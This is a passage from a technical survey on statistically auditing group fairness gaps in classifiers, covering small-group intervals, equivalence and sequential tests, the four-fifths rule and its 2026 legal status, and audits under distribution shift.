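The weighting also permits severe treatment of small groups. If γ is 1 point, a group with half the population may deviate by 2 points, a group with 5% by 20 points, and a group with 1% by any amount. If the employer's tool rejected all 100 members of group B, the weighted deviation would be 1.4 points, within a limit of 2 points. Kearns and colleagues defend the allowance as necessary because nobody can measure a tiny group's rate precisely. Ferrara and colleagues quote a survey's objection that it may leave small groups unprotected even when the unfairness is severe. The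 objection seems right for an audit, because a lack of data is a reason to report a wide interval for the group, but the weighted condition lets the tool pass.

Kearns and colleagues prove that searching the family is also computationally as hard as a standard learning problem with no known efficient solution in the worst case. But their proof suggests a practical method in which a model is trained to predict the tool's decisions from protected attributes alone. If it succeeds, the people the model picks out are a group that the tool treats differently.

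### How much data multicalibration needs

For risk scores, the matching requirement is multicalibration, meaning the scores are calibrated within every group in a family at once. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) largely settles how much data is needed to learn such scores. The paper measures a group's error by adding up the miscalibration at each score, weighted by the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and receives that score. The overall error is the largest group error.

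To reduce this error to ε, a learner needs a number of people proportional to 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration needs 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many people, compared with four times as many for ordinary calibration. Measured the same way, the original 2018 algorithm needed 1/ε⁷, and several later ones needed 1/ε⁴.

The cube comes from a trade-off between rounding error and sampling error. Suppose the learner has T people and uses K different scores. Rounding to K scores adds an error of about 1/K. Each score is shared by about T/K people, so the sampling error is about √(K/T). The two errors are equal when K is the cube root of T, and the total error is then proportional to 1/T^(1/3).

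The proof that no method does better uses a population with m equally common kinds of people, where m is roughly 1/ε. The chance of a positive outcome rises in small steps from one kind to the next. A few groups are chosen so that any multicalibrated learner must estimate each kind's rate to within about 1/m. Estimating one rate that precisely takes about m² people, so estimating all m rates takes about m³, or roughly 1/ε³.

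The methods that reach 1/ε³ produce randomised scores, so two identical applicants can receive different ones, and nobody knows whether fixed scores can do as well. The role of the number of groups is also unclear. If that number stays fixed as ε shrinks, 1/ε² is enough, because the learner can estimate one average for each combination of memberships. The 11 single-attribute groups in the Adult data give only 40 combinations, but k overlapping groups can give 2^k. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (August 2026) gives an upper bound that, for a single predicted quantity and exact optimisation, grows as 1/ε³ + ln(number of groups)/ε². Under its assumptions, extra groups add to the cubic term instead of multiplying it.

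These results are about learning good scores. Checking whether finished scores are calibrated in each group is a separate problem, with its own uniform convergence bounds. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, as it is in Kearns and colleagues' condition, because a group with 1% of the population can contribute at most 1 percentage point of error, however badly the scores fit it.

### Shrinking small groups towards the rest

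Instead of demanding more data, an auditor can use information from other groups. Shrinkage moves each group's measured rate towards the overall rate, and moves small groups further. If the overall selection rate is p and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of τ, the estimate is

overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate), where w = n/(n + p(1 − p)/τ²)

Suppose the overall rate is 30% and τ is 5 percentage points. Then p(1 − p)/τ² is 0.21/0.0025, or 84. The table shows three groups in which the tool selected 15% of members.

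| People in the group | Selected | Weight on the group's own data | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.19 | 27.1% |
| 100 | 15 | 0.54 | 21.8% |
| 2,000 | 300 | 0.96 | 15.6% |

This is equivalent to adding 84 imaginary people to each group, as in the smoothing described earlier, but here the number depends on the spread of the groups' rates. Lum and colleagues' corrected variance between groups estimates τ². The formula merges all the groups if τ is zero and leaves them separate if τ is very large.

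For the group of 20, shrinkage reduces the typical error from about 10 points to 4.5 if the group is like the others. But like smoothing, it can understate a real disparity. If the tool selects only 15% of the group's members, the estimate averages 27%, so a 15-point disparity looks like 3 points.

A Bayesian model can share information more selectively. It might describe each group's selection rate (on a log-odds scale) as the sum of an effect for race, one for age and one for sex, so it has 11 effects to estimate instead of 40 separate rates. The estimate for a group with two members then also draws on data from people of the same race, age or sex. This model fails for the classifier that selects only Black men and white women, because neither race nor sex has any effect on its own, and the model would predict 50% for everyone. Adding a term for each combination and shrinking those terms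 towards zero fixes this where the data are plentiful. Ferrara and colleagues note that James Foulds and colleagues applied a simpler Bayesian model to the counts in intersectional groups, but still used a fixed threshold to decide which groups a system treated unfairly.

### Error rates for small groups of patients

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, borrow strength to estimate error rates. They studied a model that a health system in the American Midwest used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. The error of interest is the false negative rate among patients who would have died or been readmitted without a transfer. Very few patients in a small group fall into that cell, so they rewrite the rate as

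group's false negative rate = overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed cases ÷ group's share of all cases)

If the tool misses 30% of cases overall, and a group accounts for 3% of cases but 4% of missed ones, the group's miss rate is 30% × 4/3, or 40%. This calculation is an identity, so the gain comes from estimating the two shares with statistical models. The method gives each patient whom the tool rated low-risk a probability of a bad outcome and adds up those probabilities, instead of counting a group's missed cases.

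The method assumes that a patient's group gives no further information about the outcome once the patient's medical records are known. This is a strong assumption for a fairness audit because unrecorded differences between groups are one reason a model may fail them. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates still performed well in simulations that violated it. In other simulations, with 100 to 2,000 patients, the new method always produced an estimate, while the older method, which relies on counts, sometimes had too few patients to produce one.

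In the real data on 3,649 patients, the new method greatly narrowed the interval for Black patients, only 11 of whom were in the false negative cell. It helped much less with American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who numbered about 55 (1.5% of the data). The older method estimated their false negative rate at 100% and gave no interval. The new method's estimate was more plausible, but its interval ran from 0 to 100%. Wastvedt and colleagues could also use records of 8,449 other patients to help predict group membership, but their procedure gave those records a weight of only 0.004.

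### A test that changes with group size

Ferrara and colleagues' size-adaptive test compares a group's selection rate with everyone else's. It uses the Wald interval only when the group and everyone else each include at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people. Otherwise, it adds 1 to each count, draws many possible gaps from a Dirichlet distribution, as in Barrainkua and colleagues' method, and uses the middle 95% of them as the interval. It reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

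The guarantee for large groups is that the false alarm rate approaches 5% as the sample grows. For small groups there is no such theorem, and the interval is only as good as the prior. On the Adult data, with an ordinary classifier, the two methods gave these intervals for the gap in percentage points:

| Group | People | Wald | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other race, under 18, female | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
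| Asian or Pacific Islander, over 65, male | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White, over 65, female | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The classifier selected neither person in the group of two, so the Wald interval is far too narrow, for the reason given earlier, and the bootstrap interval was identical. The Bayesian interval is sensibly wide, but with two people nearly all the information comes from the prior, which distorts the interval. The prior adds one selected and one rejected person, which centres the group's rate on 25%, above the roughly 20% for everyone else. The method therefore leans towards the group being favoured, although the classifier rejected both members. When Ferrara and colleagues took the prior from the training data instead, the interval ran from −24.0 to 1.4 points.

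They also calculated how large a group must be for the test to detect a disadvantage. If a tool rejects half of everyone, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections to show a disadvantage. If the tool rejects 90% of everyone, the group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, because 35 rejections in a row have a 2.5% probability at that rate. A Bonferroni correction for 40 groups would raise that minimum to about 70.

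Ferrara and colleagues compared the test with a fixed limit of 10 points on 20 random splits of the Adult and COMPAS data. For one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in about half the splits, but the test found no violation in any of them. They present this consistency as a sign of robustness, but a test with too few people to detect anything also gives the same result every time. The test did better on a large group in Adult, where it detected a real gap of less than 10 points that the fixed limit missed. No single limit on Kearns and colleagues' weighted deviation matched the test's results.

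The procedure doesn't correct for the number of groups. On Adult it reported 1,097 disparities over the 20 splits, or about 55 per split. With at most 89 groups, chance alone would produce four or five per split, so most of the 55 are probably real in that dataset. In a fairer system, most of the reported disparities could be false alarms. Using the Wald method for nearly every group raised the total only to 1,159, so the choice of method changed few results. Ferrara's 2026 thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, reprints this study, so it is not separate evidence.

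### Choosing whom to query

An outside auditor may have to ask a company for each of its model's decisions. Estimating k groups' selection rates to within ε by random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to k/ε². *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) reduces this number by letting the auditor choose the queries. Each query contains one person from every group, and the company reveals only how the decisions for each pair of people compare.

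The auditor starts with a family of functions that could describe these comparisons. The auditor then draws people at random and sends a query only if the functions still consistent with past answers predict different answers to it. Finally, the auditor picks any remaining function and calculates the gaps from it.

The number of queries needed depends on two measures of the family's complexity. DS is a version of the VC dimension for functions with more than two possible answers. The star number s is the size of the largest set of queries where some function in the family has, for each query in the set, another function in the family that gives a different answer to that query and the same answers to the rest. The auditor would have to ask every query in the set to rule out all these other functions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the method needs at most about min(s, DS/ε) queries, and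 any method needs at least about max(DS, min(s, 1/ε)).

This is consistent with the inverse-square rule because the auditor has extra information. The family must contain the true function, the answers are exact, and only the people the auditor asks about count toward the number of queries. The other people are still a sample, so the gap among them differs from the population gap by the usual sampling error. In an experiment on COMPAS with two groups, the method's error was 0.002 points. This error must be relative to the gap in the dataset, because a sample of about 6,000 people has a standard error of more than 1 point if selection rates are near one half.

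The main experiments used two to four groups. After 1,000 queries, the method was generally more accurate than random querying. Reconstructing the company's whole model was sometimes more accurate than the method, but it reveals much more about the model. A second version of the method allows for a company that falsifies some answers. It asks about many similar people and takes the most common reply. When up to 40% of answers could be falsified on COMPAS, its error rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 points.

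Active auditing reduces the number of queries needed, but that doesn't help when a group has few people. The employer can already run all 100 members of group B through its own tool, and the uncertainty about B comes from having only 100 members.

### Merging or dropping small groups

Wastvedt and colleagues argue that auditors should neither merge a group that is too small with others nor leave it out. In their earlier study of the COVID-19 model, they put everyone who was neither white nor Black into one category, which included both Asian and American Indian patients. The model probably performed differently for these two groups, and the combined rate hid any difference.

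Merging small groups can hide differences between them. Suppose a tool selects 30% of applicants overall, but 3 of 20 people (15%) in one small group and 9 of 20 (45%) in another. The groups' gaps from the overall rate are −15 and +15 points, with margins of error of about 16 and 22 points, so neither gap is clearly different from zero. Merged, the groups have a selection rate of exactly 30%, with a margin of 14 points. The merged result looks more precise, but collecting more data on the merged category would never reveal that the tool treats the two groups differently.

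Keeping every group separate can make estimates for small groups too imprecise to be useful, as the interval from 0 to 100% shows. Wastvedt and colleagues compromised by putting 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients in the Asian category and removing patients who reported two or more races or only "other". Some legal rules also let auditors exclude very small categories.

Merging groups is easiest to defend when the auditor has a reason, apart from the results, to expect the tool to treat them similarly, and decides on the categories before measuring anything. An auditor who tries several groupings and reports the one with the smallest gap lets chance influence the choice, as does a developer who picks among models by their measured gaps. Even after a justified merger, the auditor can easily publish the separate counts, and later audits can add to them if the tool has not changed.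 Ten audits with 20 members of a group each would provide 200 members, which would reduce the margin of error on a selection rate near 30% from 20 percentage points to about 6.

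## Confidence intervals, tests and legal thresholds for a measured gap

Suppose the employer finished its tool, drew the 2,100 held-out applicants at random and chose groups A and B before looking at any results. It then measures a gap of 6 points and has to state what the population gap might be. Several methods give an interval around the 6 points, and they disagree most when a cell is small. The employer also has to decide what it wants to show, because a test of whether any gap exists cannot show that the gap is small.

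### Intervals for a difference in rates

The Wald interval, described earlier, runs from −2.6 to 14.6 points, but it breaks down in small cells.

For a single rate, the exact interval that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934 avoids this problem. It contains every population rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the observed one or lower, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high or higher. For 24 selections out of 100, the interval runs from 16.0% to 33.6%. It contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever the size of the group.

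Exact intervals for a gap are harder to compute because two rates are unknown. Robert Newcombe's 1998 method is an approximation that works well in small samples. It starts with a Wilson interval for each group, which contains every population rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the sample rate. The standard error comes from the population rate under consideration, not from the sample. Group A's interval is 28.0% to 32.0% and group B's is 16.7% to 33.2%. The lower limit for the gap is

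gap − √( (A's rate − A's lower limit)² + (B's upper limit − B's rate)² )

and the upper limit uses the other end of each interval.

The percentile bootstrap of the signed gap, described earlier, needs no formula. The table compares these methods and Hoeffding's bound on the employer's data and on a sample in which the tool selected none of the 20 people in group B.

| Method | 24 of 100 in group B selected | 0 of 20 in group B selected |
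|---|---|---|
| Wald | −2.6 to 14.6 points | 28.0 to 32.0 points |
| Percentile bootstrap | about −3 to 14 points | about 28 to 32 points |
| Newcombe | −3.4 to 13.6 points | 13.8 to 32.0 points |
| Hoeffding | −7.9 to 19.9 points | −0.5 to 60.5 points |

With 100 people, the choice among the first three methods hardly matters. With 20 people in group B and none selected, every bootstrap resample of that group also has a rate of zero, so the bootstrap interval reflects only the uncertainty about group A. Newcombe's interval allows for a true rate in group B of up to 16%.

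The bootstrap has an advantage when some people appear more than once, as in the hospital data that Zhang and Chu audited. The auditor can resample patients instead of rows, which keeps each patient's stays together.

### A group of 42 students

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals for a very small group. It examines software that colleges use to find students at risk of not completing their programmes. Colleges usually buy such systems and cannot change them, so McConvey and colleagues built a stand-in from an Ontario college's records and tried six ways of adjusting its predictions afterwards. The favourable prediction was that a student would succeed, so a false positive was a struggling student whom advisers would not contact.

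The test set had 42,138 records, but only 42 were in the smallest gender category, "Unknown Gender". This category combined non-binary students, students who chose "Other" or declined to answer, and students with no gender on record. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 succeeded and 24 did not. Before any adjustment for fairness, the model correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18, or 66.7%, compared with 93.1% for men and 96.6% for women.

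The bootstrap interval for the 66.7% ran from 43% to 88%, and the exact interval from 41% to 87%. Newcombe's method gives an interval of 9 to 49 points for the gap between men and this group. A sample of 18 people is therefore enough to show that the model underrates successful students in this category, but not whether the problem is moderate or extreme.

One of the six methods flipped predictions until it predicted success for 34 of the 42 students, including all 18 who succeeded. The bootstrap interval for its true positive rate was 100% to 100%, for the same reason as in the table above. The exact interval is 81% to 100%. The flips also raised the number of struggling students the method missed from 7 to 16 of the 24.

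Three other methods raised the group's true positive rate from 66.7% (12 of 18 students) to 72.2% (13 of 18). Comparing the two versions' separate confidence intervals would not help to judge such a change, because both versions made predictions for the same 18 students and only the students whose predictions changed are relevant evidence.

McConvey and colleagues drew 5,000 resamples for each interval and kept each method's settings fixed, so the intervals don't include the variation from refitting the adjusted models.

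### Permutation tests

An auditor who asks only whether a gap could be due to chance can use a permutation test:

1. Keep the tool's 2,100 predictions as they are.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random among the applicants.
3. Calculate the gap between the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of shuffles with a gap at least as unlikely as the real one, in either direction. This share is the p-value.

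If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, the real group labels are as likely as any shuffled version, so a p-value below 5% occurs in at most 5% of samples. This holds for groups of any size. For yes-or-no predictions, Fisher's exact test gives the p-value without shuffling. The employer's p-value is about 0.2.

For an equal opportunity gap, the auditor should shuffle group labels only among truly positive people. Shuffling them among everyone would mix up differences in how the tool treats the groups with differences in the share of each group that is truly positive.

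The permutation test's guarantee is weaker for measures such as AUROC. Shuffling group labels tests whether two groups have the same distribution of scores and outcomes, but groups can have the same AUROC even when their score distributions are very different. The test's false positive rate for a difference in AUROC can then be higher or lower than intended. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, in both the original and the shuffled data, corrects this in large samples.

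### Why "no significant gap" does not mean a small gap

The employer's interval includes zero and its p-value is about 0.2, so it could truthfully report no statistically significant gap. But with 100 members of group B, a true gap of 6 points would be non-significant in about 72% of samples, so this result is weak evidence of equal treatment, though readers are likely to give it more weight.

Significance tests miss real gaps more often when groups are smaller. If a tool selects 30% of group A and 15% of group B, and the audit includes 20 members of B, Fisher's exact test would find no significant gap in about 82% of samples. A regulator that passed every tool without a significant gap would be applying the "optimist" rule described earlier, which gives employers a reason not to collect more data.

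In large samples, the opposite mistake is to treat a statistically significant gap as a large one. With 100,000 people in each group and selection rates near 30%, a gap of half a percentage point is 2.4 standard errors. That is statistically significant, but few people would call it large.

An equivalence test, the kind for which Watson and colleagues calculated sample sizes, puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the gap is small. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, such as 5 points in either direction, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the population gap is at least that large. Donald Schuirmann's 1987 procedure, which drug regulators use to check that a generic medicine acts like the original, does this with two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether the gap is below +5 points and the other whether it is above −5. Both succeed exactly when the whole 90%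 confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5.

The employer's 90% interval runs from −1.2 to 13.2 points, so the employer fails the equivalence test. The interval also doesn't show that the gap is above 5 points, so the result is inconclusive.

An employer worried only about harm to group B can instead report an upper confidence limit on the gap. The employer can then be 95% confident that the tool's selection rate for group B is at most 13.2 percentage points below group A's.

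The employer has to set the tolerance by judging how large a gap would matter to applicants, because statistical methods can't determine it. The employer has to decide before seeing the result, or it could pick the smallest tolerance that its tool meets.

### Adding unlabelled data

Selection rates don't depend on true outcomes, so the employer can narrow the interval for a parity gap by running its tool on more applications. For gaps in error rates, Ji and colleagues' method of estimating the missing outcomes narrows the interval, but the interval can miss the true gap if the curves the method relies on have the wrong shape.

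Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes that dependence. A second model guesses the outcome for everyone. The auditor then calculates

average guess among unlabelled people + average of (true outcome − guess) among labelled people

The second term corrects the guesses if they are too high or too low on average. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the guesses divided by the number of unlabelled people, plus the variance of the guesses' errors divided by the number of labelled people.

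Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of the group B patients whom its model rated low-risk have a disease. Doctors have reviewed the records of a random 100 of these patients, and another 5,000 are unreviewed. If 20% have the disease, the 100 reviews alone give a 95% margin of error of 7.8 percentage points. If a model's guesses about all 5,100 patients account for half of the variance in outcomes, combining them with the reviews reduces the margin to 5.6 points, about the same as if doctors had reviewed nearly 200 records.

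Poor guesses make the interval wider but don't bias it. A later version, PPI++, gives the guesses less weight when the labelled data show they are of little use, so in large samples the interval is no wider than the ordinary one. Both versions require the labelled people to be a random draw from the same population as the others. The doctors' reviews meet this condition, but job performance data that cover only the people an employer hired do not.

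### What an outside auditor should ask for

Outside auditors also depend on what a company lets them see. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much it helps auditors to have access to the inside of a model, queries to it, and computing power.

The fairness part of the study used 1,650 small neural networks trained as yes-or-no classifiers on synthetic data. Rewarding or penalising the gap between two groups during training gave the classifiers a wide range of parity gaps. Another network was then trained as an auditor to estimate each classifier's parity gap from its responses to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. At higher levels of access, the auditor also received the classifier's raw scores and hidden-layer activity.

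With a moderately large auditing network, going from few queries to many reduced the average error of the estimate by 4 to 10 points. Using a larger auditing network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and giving the auditor more access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3. Goyal and colleagues explain that a parity gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs gains little from seeing how the model produced them.

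An auditor can also subtract one group's sample rate from the other's, without a network. With 50 queries per group and rates near one half, the standard error of that difference is 10 percentage points. The auditing network had also learned what gaps to expect from 1,155 other classifiers. An auditor of one company's tool would rarely have such a collection, so the sizes of these errors are a poor guide to real audits, but the ranking of the three resources is more likely to hold in them.

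Two features of the experiment affect the smallest differences. The experiment estimated each classifier's "true" gap from 10,000 points. If a fifth of those points were in the smaller group, as in the classifiers' training data, sampling error could make a perfect auditor appear wrong by about 1 percentage point on average. Some reported comparisons also use the best of 64 runs on the test set, which makes every setting look better than it would in a typical run.

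Access to the model mattered far more for detecting false answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a company that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions could detect this no better than by guessing, but access to the hidden layers improved detection. None of the intervals above protects an auditor from such a company.

### Testing the same tool month after month

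The intervals and tests so far are valid for one look at the data. If an employer repeats the test each month as applications accumulate, and stops when it finds a significant gap, it has many chances of a false alarm. With ten equally spaced looks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% when the true gap is zero.

Ben Chugg and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that the auditor can check after every applicant. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the tool favours group A. For each new pair of applicants, one from each group, the auditor updates the stake:

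new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (A's result − B's result))

A result is 1 if the tool selects the applicant and 0 if not, and λ is the fraction of the stake that the auditor bets, chosen before seeing the pair of results. If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, each bet is fair, and the expected stake stays at 1 whatever the betting strategy. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore report a gap at the 5% level if the stake reaches 20, and can otherwise continue indefinitely.

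If the tool selects 30% of group A and 24% of group B, the best bet is about 15% of the stake, and the stake reaches 20 after about 660 pairs on average. In practice the auditor has to learn the fraction from earlier pairs and may also need to bet in both directions, which takes more data. The employer has 20 applicants from group A for each one from group B, so it can roughly halve the number of members of B it needs by comparing each one with the average of 20 members of A.

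The same idea gives confidence sequences, which are intervals that contain the true gap at every look simultaneously with 95% probability. They are wider than an ordinary interval at any single look, so an employer that plans to audit once should use the ordinary interval.

### Ratios and the four-fifths rule

The US four-fifths rule uses the ratio of the groups' selection rates, which is exactly 0.80 for the employer. An interval for a ratio usually comes from the delta method, which approximates the error in a smooth function of an estimate as the estimate's error, if small, multiplied by the function's slope. The slope of the natural logarithm at p is 1/p, so the logarithm of a sample rate has a variance of about (1 − p)/(np).

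For the employer, this gives 0.70/600 for group A and 0.76/24 for group B. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is the square root of their sum, 0.18. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the log ratio and converting back gives an interval for the ratio from 0.56 to 1.14. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) applies the delta method to the ratio itself, which gives an interval from 0.52 to 1.08. The two methods agree in large samples, and both are unreliable if the tool selects almost nobody in one of the groups.

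The measured ratio can easily fall on the wrong side of 0.80. Suppose the tool selects 30% of both groups in the population. If group A's sample rate is exactly 30%, group B's falls below four-fifths of it in about 8% of samples with 100 members of B, and about 24% of samples with 20. Chance variation in A's rate raises the 8% to about 10%. With 100 members of B, the opposite error is more common. If the true ratio is 0.70, the measured ratio is 0.80 or higher in about a quarter of samples.

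Showing that a tool violates the rule can take much more data than showing that it complies. If the true rates are equal, the employer needs about 340 members of B for an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the ratio is above 0.80. If the true ratio is 0.70, the employer needs about 2,200 for an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% upper limit is below 0.80, because 0.70 is closer to 0.80 than 1 is.

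### The Uniform Guidelines and their status in 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a substantially different rate that disadvantages a group. A smaller difference can still be adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not be if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar uses of the test elsewhere.

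In an example the agencies gave in 1979, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, a ratio of 0.75, but the agencies would not assume adverse impact without other evidence. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black applicants would have had the higher rate.

Courts have also used significance tests. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" from the expected number would make social scientists doubt that it was due to chance. Courts later applied this standard to employment cases. The employer's gap is 1.3 standard deviations from zero, below that threshold.

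The Guidelines lost much of their official support in 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC enforces Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines by name but lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). It does not change Title VII or end private or state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

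On June 24, the White House's regulatory office renewed the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements without change until June 30, 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. That rule took effect on July 31 and changes little in practice for private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

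The EEOC plans to go further. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the agency's regulatory agenda includes a final rule to rescind the Guidelines and a proposed rule to rescind the related recordkeeping requirements. The National Law Review points out that such an agenda states intentions and does not change the law. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposed rescission for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the article's description fits the Uniform Guidelines. Until a rescission is final, the four-fifths rule stays in federal regulations, but the two agencies that would enforce it no longer support the theory behind it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that they dropped the theory after a 2025 executive order, and that the June opinion can complicate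 employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools.

The statistics do not depend on what happens to the rule. An employer that drops the 0.80 threshold must still decide how large a gap to tolerate if it wants to show that its tool treats groups similarly, and a private plaintiff can still present a measured gap as evidence in court.

### Audit rules in New York City and the European Union

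Goyal and colleagues cite New York City's Local Law 144, among other laws, as evidence of momentum for mandatory audits. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. Auditors calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divide each rate by the rate of the most selected category to get an impact ratio. The rules set no minimum ratio and do not require confidence intervals.

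Dividing by the highest sample rate makes the impact ratios too low on average. Suppose an audit covers ten categories of 100 people each, and the tool selects 30% of every category in the population. The highest sample rate would average about 37%, and the other nine categories would have an average impact ratio of about 0.79. An employer that applied the four-fifths rule to these ratios would find apparent violations in a tool with no gap in the population.

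Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify this and report the category's size and selection rate. Because the limit is a share of the data, it doesn't reflect how much evidence there is about a category. In an audit of 100,000 people, an auditor could leave out a category of 1,900, even though the margin of error on its selection rate would be only about 2 percentage points. In an audit of 200 people, the auditor would have to report a ratio for a category of 4. In McConvey and colleagues' test set, the group with the clearest sign of a problem had 42 students, or 0.1% of the total, so an auditor using the same limit could have left it out.

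The city's rules also let an employer use test data when it has too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. They do not define the phrase. It could reasonably mean that the audit should be large enough to detect a gap that matters, but an employer could also take it to mean that some result must be significant at the 5% level.

The European Union has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers of hiring tools will have to examine their data for possible biases and use data with "appropriate statistical properties" for the people concerned. The Act sets no maximum gap, minimum cell size or required test. In discrimination cases, the EU's Court of Justice leaves national courts to judge the statistics. In *Enderby* (1993), it asked whether the figures cover enough people and whether they reflect only chance or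 short-term effects. An equivalence test with a stated tolerance would be useful evidence in both the US and the EU, but neither requires one.

### A procedure for one measured gap

An evaluator with a finished tool and a held-out sample could proceed as follows:

1. Before scoring the sample, write down the groups, the rate to compare, which group's rate to subtract from which, and the largest acceptable gap. With several groups, divide the 5% error rate among them.
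2. Count the people in each cell, and the numbers selected and rejected. Count a person who appears several times once.
3. Calculate the signed gap and its 90% interval by Newcombe's method. If people appear more than once, bootstrap by person instead, unless everyone in a cell has the same prediction. For a legal ratio, use the interval based on logarithms.
4. If the whole interval is within the tolerance, report that the gap is acceptably small. If it is entirely outside, report that the gap is too large. Otherwise report that the data cannot settle the question, and give the interval.
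5. In the last case, calculate how many more people the smallest cell needs. Add unlabelled data if a random subset has known outcomes, or switch to a sequential test on new applicants if the tool is already in use.
6. Publish the counts for every group, including those too small for a verdict, so that later audits of the same tool can add to them.

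## Held-out data that do not represent the population

The intervals described so far assume that the held-out rows are a random draw from the population of interest. When they are not, the measured gap also contains systematic error, and the interval does not account for it.

### A narrow interval in the wrong place

Suppose an employer tests a hiring tool on 10,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, the tool selects 70% of the people who would do the job well and 10% of the others. In the test data, 20% of each group would do the job well, so the tool selects 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22% of each group. The measured gap in selection rates is zero, with a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points.

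The employer then uses the tool in a region where only 10% of the applicants from group B would do the job well. The tool selects 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 10 = 16% of B there and still 22% of A. The gap is 6 points, more than five times the margin. Testing a million people from each group would have reduced the margin to 0.1 points without changing the estimate.

The equal opportunity gap is zero in both places, because the tool still finds 70% of the good candidates in each group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove more generally that equalized odds, which includes equal opportunity, carries over exactly if the truly positive members of each group have the same mix of features in both places, and so do the truly negative ones. Only the group's base rate, the share of its members who are truly positive, may change. Each group's selection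 rate then changes by the change in its base rate times the difference between its true and false positive rates, so a useful classifier keeps its demographic parity only if these changes happen to be equal across groups.

In their simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed near 3 points however much the base rates changed, while the parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 20 points. They built the data to satisfy the assumption, so the simulations check the algebra but cannot show how often real populations change this way. If good candidates in the new region have different kinds of CV, the true positive rates may change too.

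### Combining old labels with new applications

An employer entering a new region has applications from there but no job outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan combine these unlabelled rows with labelled rows from the old region. Their method runs the calculation above in reverse. If the tool selects 16% of group B in the new region, B's base rate there must be (16 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 10%. The method then uses the base rates to estimate the new parity gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in that estimate is at most the sum, over the groups, of

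( C₁/(κ√m) + C₂/√n ) × √ln(G/δ)

Here m is the number of unlabelled rows for the group, n is its number of labelled rows, and G is the number of groups. κ is a lower bound on the difference between the true and false positive rates in every group. The theorem does not give values for the constants C₁ and C₂.

The first term is the error in estimating the new base rate from unlabelled rows. It contains κ because a tool's selections give little information about how many candidates are good if it selects good and bad ones at similar rates. The second term is the error in the true and false positive rates estimated from the labelled rows. More applications from the new region shrink only the first term.

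With 10,000 unlabelled applicants from group B and 100 labelled ones, of whom 20 are good candidates, nearly all of the error in the estimated base rate comes from the labelled rows. The estimate is 10%, with a standard error of 0.6 points from the unlabelled rows alone. Including the uncertainty from the labelled rows raises the standard error to 5.3 points.

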